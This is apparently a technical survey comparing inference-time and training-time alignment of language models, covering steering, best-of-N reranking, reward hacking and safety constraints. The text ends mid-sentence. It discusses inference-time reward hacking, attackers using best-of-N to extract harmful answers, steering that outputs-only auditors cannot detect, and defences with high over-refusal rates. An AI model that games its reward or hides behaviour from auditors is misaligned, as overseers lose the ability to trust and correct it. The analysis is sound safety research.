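# Inference-time alignment compared with training-time alignment: exposure, observability, and safety and privacy guarantees

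## Where alignment can act: in the weights or at serving time

Aligning a language model means getting it to answer the way people want: to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and stay truthful. Training-time alignment changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and steers the outputs while the model serves users. The base model is the model being steered, which may already have had alignment training. The serving stack is everything that runs around the weights when a request comes in.

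Most products align models both in the weights and at serving time. *InfAlign* (2024) proposes training models for the procedure that will later serve them, because an aligned model rarely reaches users unchanged. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, gives the usual reason for aligning at serving time, which is that alignment training is expensive, and inflexible once a large model is in use. Where alignment happens also affects where information about people ends up, who can see it, and whether a test or proof that held for the weights still holds for the answers users get.

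### One request through the serving stack

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant. One company trained the model, another runs it on its servers, and the chain built the product. A customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

Before the model computes anything, software assembles the input text. It places a system prompt, which the customer normally never sees, before the question. This prompt might restrict the assistant to medicines and tell it to send urgent cases to a doctor. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called URIAL that brings a model without alignment training close to fine-tuned ones using only one system prompt and three worked examples.

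The text then passes through the model's layers, each of which produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Whoever runs the model can strengthen or weaken a behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) did this for truthfulness. It uses labelled question-and-answer pairs to find a direction in the activations that is associated with factually correct statements, then shifts the activations in that direction during generation.

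Out of the last layer comes one number z for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Guided decoding adds a score from a second model before this step, so that z_w becomes z_w + λ·s_w, where s_w is the score for token w and λ sets how much weight the score gets. If the answer to the ibuprofen question can start only with "Yes" or "Ask" (as in "Ask your pharmacist"), and the base model gives each 50%, adding 2.2 to the number for "Ask" multiplies its odds by e^2.2, about 9. "Ask" then has a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%. In a variant called contrastive decoding, the added score comes from the difference between two models' numbers. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DExperts, which favours tokens to which an "expert" model assigns high probability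 and an "anti-expert", such as a model of toxic text, assigns low probability. Shifting token probabilities is also practical at scale. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points to watermarking systems such as SynthID-Text, which bias the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made.

The stack can also choose among finished answers. In best-of-N, the model writes N answers, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rates each one, and the stack returns the highest-scoring one to the customer.

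A filter may then check the chosen answer. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such filters into fixed rules, small classifiers, language models acting as judges, and combinations of these. Filters can block an answer, remove parts of it or trigger a new attempt.

Finally, a router can send the request to a different model, before or after the first one has answered. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains a router to choose among several "aligners", each fine-tuned beforehand against one kind of harm. Few systems use all of these points, and the order varies.

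### The training route

Alignment in the weights usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

The next ingredient is preference data, records of which of two answers a person judged better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labelers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. From these comparisons the OpenAI team trained a reward model, which takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number r(x, y). Only differences between scores carry meaning:

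P(a person prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a summary that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training minimises −log σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the rejected summary), averaged over all comparisons.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and maximised

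R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the model under training and the original fine-tuned model give to the answer. Averaged over the new model's answers, the log term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

In the ibuprofen example, if training moves the split between "Yes" and "Ask" from 50/50 to 10/90, the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. A milder move to 40/60 gives 0.02, and no change gives exactly 0. Unlike an everyday distance, KL divergence depends on direction, and the divergence of the old model from the new is 0.51. The formula does not depend on how the change came about, so the push of 2.2 in the serving stack, which produced the same 10/90 split without changing any weights, gives the same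 KL divergence.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. When they optimised too hard against an early reward model, its scores ended up being the opposite of labelers' preferences.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same sequence to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. This method leaves no reward model to protect or steal, and the comparisons shape the language model's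 weights directly.

### From reranking to a family of methods

Choosing among finished outputs predates chatbots. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats best-of-N as a case of reranking, which machine translation systems have long used. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N mostly to measure what a scoring function rewards, by sampling many summaries and keeping the one that scored highest. This was simpler than fine-tuning their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days.

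In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-3 model to answer questions by browsing the web, then compared two ways of using the same reward model. The first was best-of-64 reranking, which samples 64 answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. People preferred these answers to those of the plain fine-tuned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggested that reranking's extra computation and the chance to visit more websites explained part of the gap. Their best system still used reranking, and adding reinforcement learning to it helped little.

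Surveys now cover dozens of methods and sort them in different ways. Pan and colleagues sort them by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the step-by-step choice of tokens. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups them by where they act, at the input, internal or output level. Bai and colleagues use three tiers: controls around the model, manipulations inside it, and systems of several models. Their middle tier includes pruning, which permanently removes weights and so falls outside inference-time alignment in the strict sense.

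Results depend on where the intervention is made. Si and colleagues tested eight methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changes to the prompt reduced unsafe answers but tended to worsen truthfulness and bias, and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Changes to the model's internals did better on truthfulness and bias but often reduced general usefulness. Output-level methods produced modest gains and did little damage.

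Pan and colleagues made a smaller comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat, which already had safety training. The model withstood 37.6% of the attacks in the SafeEdit test set. A fine-tuned defence raised this to 94.6%, but the model then refused 54% of harmless questions. A steering method reached 97.8% and refused under 1% of harmless questions, while a method that checks finished answers reached 98.0% and refused 36%. The comparison covers one small, old model and one method of each kind, which is too little to rank the approaches. It does test serving-time methods on top of safety training, which is how they are usually used in practice.

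### Who can see what

Six parties have a stake in a deployed model. In the pharmacy example, the developer trained it, the host runs the serving stack, the pharmacy chain is the application builder and the customer is the user. Behind the developer stand the people whose judgements became preference data. An outside auditor, perhaps a researcher or a regulator, wants to know how the whole thing behaves. Their normal view is roughly this:

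| Party | The weights | The serving stack |
|---|---|---|
| People who supplied preference data | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them | Nothing; they saw only the answers they compared |
| Developer | Everything | Everything if it is also the host, otherwise little |
| Host | Everything, since it runs them | Everything |
| Application builder | Nothing through a commercial interface; everything if the weights are public | Its own prompt and filters, the answers, sometimes token probabilities |
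| User | As for the public | The answers, and any notices the host or builder chooses to show |
| Outside auditor | As for the public, unless granted access | Answers and response times, sometimes token probabilities |

The surveys contradict each other about what access decoding methods need, and the table helps explain why. Bai and colleagues list these methods among the controls that work on a closed model behind an interface. Si and colleagues restrict them to models with public weights, because the methods need the numbers z. Si and colleagues are mostly right for application builders, since many interfaces hide those numbers or show only a few, although a model's host always has them.

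Transparency also differs between the host and an outside auditor. Si and colleagues count auditability among the advantages of methods that need no training, because operators can log every intervention, give it a version number and roll it back, but the host holds that log. Camargo proves a simple result about an auditor who sees only outputs. Let P be the base model's distribution over next tokens and Q any other distribution that puts weight only on tokens possible under P. Guided decoding with the score s_w = (1/λ)·log(Q(w)/P(w)) produces exactly Q, so its outputs look identical to those of a different model whose weights produce Q without steering. An auditor who finds that the pharmacy's assistant says "Ask" 90% of the time therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether training or steering is responsible.

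This proof shows only that perfect imitation is possible in principle. A host would need to know Q for every prompt to imitate another model perfectly, and Camargo accepts that response times, token probabilities or controlled experiments can reveal a steering layer. But the proof does show that noticing a bias is different from finding its cause.

### Whether filters and routers count

Authors disagree on what counts as "alignment". *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the word narrowly, for modifying the decoding process while the base model stays frozen. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls sampling, evaluating and selecting answers the standard framework, which makes a plain filter a borderline case. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) explicitly exclude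 output guardrails and moderation filters because these change neither the model's parameters nor the context it works from. They add that the exclusion is not a claim about regulatory relevance. Si and colleagues exclude any filter that needs training because of cost; taken literally, their rule would also exclude best-of-N with a trained reward model.

By contrast, Pan and colleagues count filtering as alignment after decoding, and *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists rule-based filters under inference-time safety alignment. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a separate "defender" reads each request first, blocks the clearly dangerous ones and passes the rest on with a safety note attached. A definition that included the note but not the blocking would cover only part of that system.

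The wider definition is better for questions of exposure and guarantees. Users receive only what the filter lets through, a filter that compares answers with stored text can reveal that text, and a router can send the request to a model without the first model's training. The narrow view is right that a filter leaves the model's own tendencies unchanged, so they return as soon as the filter is switched off. But the same is true of system prompts and steering vectors, which nobody proposes to exclude.

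The line between training-time and inference-time alignment can also matter legally. European Commission guidelines compare the compute used to modify a general-purpose model with one third of its original training compute to help decide when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg object, as Afdideh and colleagues report, that steering activations can change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no compute.

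### Three questions for any method

Alignment methods differ in how much they expose, including the preference data used to train a reward model. The reward model can stay inside the developer's laboratory once reinforcement learning is over, but best-of-N uses it to choose every answer, so every answer carries some trace of the comparisons behind it. Some people may also want to keep prompts, steering vectors and lists of blocked text secret, or others may have a right to know about them.

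Alignment methods differ in who can observe them. A leak that only the host could exploit calls for different protection from one that any user can trigger with the right questions. An arrangement that hides a safeguard from attackers also hides it from auditors.

Guarantees established in training may not fully carry over to serving. Safety training yields test results, such as a refusal rate, which describe the weights under a particular prompt and decoding rule and may not hold under another. Differential privacy gives a proven mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output, but the proof covers only the data that went through the protected computation. It does not cover a reward model, trained on other people's judgements, that the host later adds to the serving stack.

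## Best-of-N reranking with a reward model

Best-of-N returns whichever of N answers the reward model scores highest. It needs only finished answers from the base model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used inference-time alignment technique. Because the method is simple, researchers can calculate how far it shifts a model's answers and at what point it starts to make them worse.

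### How selection changes the answers

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has only three answers to the ibuprofen question. It gives a bare "Yes" 50% of the time, "Ask your pharmacist" 40% of the time, and an explanation that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure 10% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

With N = 4, the customer gets the bare "Yes" only if all four draws produce it, and the probability of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. "Ask" wins when no draw contains the explanation and at least one is "Ask", which has probability 0.9⁴ − 0.5⁴, or about 59%. The explanation wins the remaining 34% of the time. With N = 16, the explanation wins 81% of the time, "Ask" wins 19%, and "Yes" almost never wins.

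Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns answer y with probability

P_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a random answer from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

Best-of-N can multiply the probability of an answer by at most N, because the answer can reach the user only if at least one of the N draws produces it. If the base model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million requests, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, however bad the reward model is. A safety result measured on the base model's weights therefore still applies in weakened form, provided that the prompts and sampling settings stay the same.

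The ceiling offers little protection when the base rate is higher. If 1% of a model's answers to a request are harmful, someone who draws 100 answers and keeps the worst will get a harmful one 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues point out that attackers already use best-of-N this way, with a scoring function that favours harmful answers.

### Drift from the base model and win rate

To calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model, replace each answer by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. If ties are rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the base model, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the selected answers. Since the average of ln u among them is −1/N, this comes to

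KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

For N = 16, that is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The value grows slowly with N and is still below 6 nats at N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the N draws, and too high when the model has few plausible answers. In the three-answer example, the true value at N = 16 is 1.57. With two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. Overestimating is the safer error for anyone who wants to keep a served model close to a tested one.

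The other common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the steered answer beats a fresh answer from the base model. Each comparison uses N + 1 answers drawn from the base model: N for best-of-N to choose from and one to compare against. Each answer is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). Ties can only lower this figure, so for N = 16 the win rate is at most 16/17, about 94%.

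However, this calculation uses the reward model's own scores to decide which answer wins, so a model that rewarded only length would also produce a 94% win rate. For WebGPT's best-of-64 answers, the formula allows a win rate of 98%, but human judges preferred them 68% of the time.

### The same target as fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result has a simple form. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of an answer, q(y) for the new model's and r(y) for the score. The quantity to maximise is

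Σ q(y)·r(y) − β·Σ q(y)·ln[q(y)/p(y)]

Now define a candidate solution:

q*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln[q*(y)/p(y)] + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β·ln Z − β·KL(q‖q*). Since ln Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, q* is the unique optimum.

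In the pharmacy example with β = 1, the optimum gives "Yes" 21%, "Ask" 47% and the explanation 32%. Halving β weakens the penalty and changes these probabilities to 6%, 33% and 61%.

For a real model, nobody can calculate q* directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Fine-tuning gets near it by adjusting the weights. *Soft best-of-N* gets near it by sampling. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it, the host draws N answers as before but then picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability

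exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. With a very large β, all N answers are equally likely to be chosen, so the user gets the base model's behaviour.

Divided by N, the denominator is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers in the pool, which converges to Z as the pool grows. The output probability therefore approaches p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is q*. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of q* from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N.

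Bringing this limit below 0.1 nats takes 14 draws with β = 0.5 and about 55,000 with β = 0.1. Soft best-of-N can thus match mild fine-tuning with few draws, but the guarantee is of little practical use for a strong push towards high scores.

Ordinary best-of-N has no such guarantee in general. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-N earns clearly less reward than the maximum possible at the same KL divergence until N reaches about 50. In another three-output example, Beirami and colleagues measured win rate instead of reward and found that best-of-N came very close to the optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, even though its output probabilities differed visibly from the optimal ones.

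*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution, adds one so that there is always an answer, and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible at the same average reward. A host can then adjust the strength of alignment by changing the Poisson mean, whereas fine-tuning would need a separate run for each strength.

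Fine-tuning and best-of-N reranking can aim at the same behaviour, but they differ greatly in what the host has to run. Fine-tuning stores the result in the weights, so each request needs one generation. Best-of-16 has to generate 16 responses per request and score each with the reward model, which must therefore be available every time.

In best-of-N reranking, whoever hosts the model also holds a reward model trained on people's judgements. The selected answers can leak information about those judgements unless the host adds noise to the selection. Unlike the user, the host also sees the rejected answers and their scores.

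The host can correct a bad reward model, or add a safety constraint to the score, without retraining the language model. It can also quickly make the outputs worse, and someone who inspects only the language model's weights will not detect the change.

### Moving best-of-N into the weights

Developers can also fine-tune a model on answers selected by best-of-N. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta did this with Llama 2. Later methods are designed to reproduce the whole distribution of best-of-N answers, so that a single sample from the new model behaves like the best of N samples from the old one.

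Training can reach this target because, when every individual answer is improbable, P_N(y) is approximately N·p(y)·F(y)^(N−1). This is the formula for q* with ln F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). An ideal fine-tuning run would therefore produce the best-of-16 distribution if it rewarded the logarithm of each answer's percentile and set β to 1/15.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to match the best-of-N distribution, which avoids sampling and ranking N answers at serving time. They measure the mismatch with a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalises the new model for missing answers that best-of-N would give, and the other penalises it for giving answers that best-of-N would rarely give.

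To save computation, BOND compares the model with a moving anchor, a reference copy updated during training, so that improvements build up. If the anchor behaves like best-of-4, the best of four answers from the anchor behaves like best-of-16 from the original model. On Google's Gemma models, BOND did better than other forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback on several benchmarks. BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), also distils the best-of-N distribution into a model through fine-tuning.

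After distillation, the host generates only one response per request and no longer needs the reward model, which can stay with the developer. Evaluators can again learn what users get by testing the weights alone, at least if nothing else in the serving stack changes the outputs. With live best-of-N, they have to test the base model, the reward model and the value of N together.

If a group of labelers withdraws its data, a host using best-of-N can retrain and replace the reward model. A developer who has distilled the same preferences into the language model has to repair the language model itself, and if its weights are public, the old version stays in circulation.

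Distillation also weakens the limit on dangerous answers. Live best-of-N cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of N, because it only selects among N answers sampled from the base model. A distilled model writes its own answers and matches the best-of-N distribution only approximately, so this limit is no longer guaranteed and has to be tested. Distillation also doesn't correct the reward model's errors, so if best-of-N prefers bad answers, a faithful copy will too.

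### When more candidates make answers worse

Suppose 30% of the pharmacy assistant's answers are good, 69% are useless, and 1% recommend an invented dose so confidently that the reward model scores them highest. The user gets a good answer when the pool contains at least one good answer and no invented dose, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

A single draw is good 30% of the time. This rate peaks at 88% with N = 10, then falls to 53% with N = 64 and 37% with N = 100. The average score rises throughout, so a host who monitors only scores would see steady improvement.

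Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They consider a setting, such as N, for which increasing the value raises both the expected score and the KL divergence. They define inference-time reward hacking as occurring when true quality falls beyond some value of the setting while the score keeps rising. They call this value the hacking threshold.

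They also prove that, under certain conditions that best-of-N meets, expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They describe this as the inevitability of reward hacking, which overstates the theorem, since quality may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then recover. The proof is useful in practice because if quality has a peak, it has only one, so a search can find it.

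Their remedy, HedgeTune, carries out that search. It needs a set of answers with both the reward model's scores and true quality ratings. It converts the scores to percentiles u and finds the N at which the expected true quality t(u) stops rising:

∫ t(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

This condition sets the derivative of average quality under the density N·u^(N−1) to zero. For soft best-of-N, the best setting is the one at which a higher percentile is no longer associated with higher quality among the answers users would receive.

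In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They made the reward model's scores rise with true quality except among its highest-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

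A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The team trained reward models of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Reward hacking appeared in some runs, and tuning N or β avoided the decline in true reward. Where the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best setting was to ignore the small model and use the base model.

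HedgeTune's weak point is its calibration data, which must include true ratings. If those were easy to get, there would be less need for a reward model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. The threshold also depends on the prompts, so a value tuned on general health questions may be wrong for questions about drug interactions.

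Later work builds on the idea. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several models and uses a small calibration set to choose their weights, including negative weights for models that favor the wrong responses. Its analysis also shows that adding more reward models soon stops helping if they make the same mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that soft selection reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor.

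### Coverage and the limits of an imperfect reward model

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method can do when the reward model makes mistakes. They measure regret, the difference in average true quality between an ideal way of answering and the selection method. Two quantities determine how low regret can be.

The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and true quality, over answers from the base model. Coverage describes how much of the ideal behaviour the base model already produces. If π* is the ideal way of answering and p the base model, then

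C = average of π*(y)/p(y), over answers drawn from π*

Large values of C mean poor coverage. For example, if the ideal is always to give one particular answer, and the base model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

A reward model can have a low average error and still be very wrong about rare answers. An answer with probability 1/C contributes only 1/C of its squared error to the average, so the reward model can be wrong about it by as much as ε·√C. For example, if quality is measured from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the reward model can be wrong by 0.2 on the answer that matters, and in the worst case the regret is at least 0.05. More computation cannot remove this regret, because it adds no information about the answers' true quality.

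For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that regret is at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

The C/N term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The √(N·ε²) term rises, because selection can multiply the probability of an overrated answer by up to N. At the best N, the bound is about (C·ε²)^(1/3), compared with (C·ε²)^(1/2) for an ideal method, or roughly 0.34 against 0.20 in the example. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which no value of N does better than the cube-root rate.

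The trouble is that N has two jobs. It controls both how widely the host searches and how much it trusts the reward model. Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, uses a separate setting β for trust. It aims to return each answer with probability

p(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and calculate the λ for which the average weight max(0, (r − λ)/β) in the pool is 1.
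2. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, scaled so that an answer with the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one extra draw from the base model.

In the three-answer pharmacy example with β = 1, λ is −0.4. The weights are 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4, which give "Yes" 20%, "Ask" 56% and the explanation 24%. An answer's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas in q* it grows exponentially. An overrated answer can therefore gain only a limited advantage, and a larger N does not increase it. Huang and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best possible rate if β is well chosen, and that its quality never drops below a fixed level as N grows.

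They tested both methods with up to 8,192 draws per question. The results for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the school mathematics test GSM8K show the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
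| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no alignment. With the better ones, the methods performed about equally. The comparison also somewhat favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. The quality of the reward model seems to have mattered more than the selection rule.

### Is best-of-N optimal after all?

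Block, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, and Sriraman reached a more favourable conclusion in March 2026. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when the goal is a high win rate.

The win rate here uses true quality as the judge, unlike the 94% above. Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks wrongly. They argue that this measure fits how people train and use reward models. The training comparisons show only which answer is better, and multiplying every score by ten would greatly change the squared error without changing which answer best-of-N selects.

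Their bound adds the same two terms as before. The first is the loss from hacking, which is at most about N·e if the reward model misranks a share e of pairs. The second is the part of the ideal behaviour that N draws are too few to reach. They also show that no other selection method can do substantially better in the worst case.

Both results are correct because they measure losses differently. Suppose an error leads the host to return an answer from the 90th percentile of true quality instead of the 99th. The win rate falls by nine points, regardless of how much the two answers differ in quality. Average quality might hardly change, or it might fall sharply if the best answers are far better than the rest. The cases that Huang and colleagues constructed rely on rare answers that greatly affect average quality but barely affect the win rate.

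When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree. The ideal is then to give only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, so the probability of every correct answer must rise by the same factor. Huang and colleagues had already shown that best-of-N is close to optimal in this case, which is probably why they found so little difference between the methods in their mathematics tests.

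Win rate is a sensible goal for tone or readability, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much. It is a poor goal for the pharmacy, because an answer that sends a customer to hospital counts as one lost comparison, just as a clumsily worded answer would. The size of the loss matters for safety, which favours the measure that Huang and colleagues use, but ordinary preference data doesn't directly measure that size.

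The papers agree that too large an N leads to reward hacking. As a fix, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M by score and returning one of these at random. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the host picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. No answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of M, and a larger N only makes the selection more precise.

This protection slightly lowers the win rate when the reward model is the judge. With many draws, the rule amounts to sampling from the base model's answers above a score threshold, which Beirami and colleagues had analysed as "rewind-and-repeat". A threshold rule that moves the model by 1.84 nats wins about 92% of comparisons, against 94% for best-of-16. M also needs tuning, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to stay dominant wherever hosts do not need quality to keep rising with N.

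### Learning the reward from limited data

All of this theory takes the reward model as given and treats its error as a number. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) also covers learning the reward model. In its setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the base model produces an acceptable answer with probability at least γ. The training data consists of prompts with several answers each, where people have marked the acceptable ones.

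Hanneke and colleagues show that learning which answers are acceptable and then picking one that the learned rule accepts can fail even when the task is easy. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. A is always acceptable, while B is acceptable for some prompts and not for others, with no pattern. No finite amount of data can teach a model when B is acceptable, so a learned rule may wrongly accept B on a new prompt, and a host that relies on the rule may return it. The task is easy because it is enough to return A whenever it is in the pool, and B only when A is missing.

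Caution does not always help either. A fully cautious rule accepts an answer only if it is acceptable under every explanation that fits the data. In another of their examples, which of two answers is acceptable depends on the explanation, so the rule rejects both and returns nothing.

Their solution is to train a model to pick the acceptable answer from a pair in which only one is acceptable. For each request, the model compares every pair of answers in the pool, and the host returns the answer with the most wins. Suppose the pool contains B bad answers and at least one good one. If the comparisons are correct, each good answer beats all B bad ones and so has at least B wins. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins, and the winner is always good.

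Hanneke and colleagues prove that such learning is possible from finite data exactly when a number they call the *alignment dimension* is finite. In a list of prompts that each have two answers, one answer to each prompt can be labeled good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list for which every possible labeling fits at least one of the possible reward functions. A learner that has seen the labels for some pairs in such a list can infer nothing about the pairs it has not seen.

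The tournament takes more computation per request than best-of-N. If 30% of the base model's answers are acceptable and the host wants at most 5% failures, the theorem from Hanneke and colleagues requires 13 answers per request. Comparing every pair takes 78 comparisons, while best-of-13 needs only 13 scores. The amount of training data required also grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. The negative results apply to learned rules that only accept or reject answers. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a reward model with graded scores, the kind best-of-N normally uses, could succeed without the tournament.

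## A safety constraint applied during decoding: Lagrangian reward augmentation

Best-of-N ranks answers by a single score, but a helpful answer can also be dangerous. A host that cares about both has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm, and hosts usually set this tradeoff by hand. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate it instead. They take a limit on harm that developers had previously imposed during fine-tuning and apply it at serving time, without changing the model's weights.

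### Safe RLHF, the training-time original

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which ordinary preference data combines. Crowdworkers first labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers separately on each criterion. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

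A reward model r was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model c was trained on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The labels also set the zero point, so that harmful answers should score above 0 and harmless ones below.

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below 0. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights to increase reward minus λ times cost and adjusting λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Adjusting λ this way worked better than any of the seven fixed values they tried. Three rounds of training reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful from 53% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B,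 which had no safety training, to 2.5%.

### Putting a price on harm

Lagrangian reward augmentation, or LARA, keeps the two models and scores each answer by

r_λ(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has two answers to the ibuprofen question. The first gives a full dosing schedule without a warning, with r = 2.0 and c = 1.5. The second explains the risk to blood pressure and recommends asking a pharmacist, with r = 1.4 and c = 0.2. With λ = 0, the first wins by 0.6. The scores are equal when

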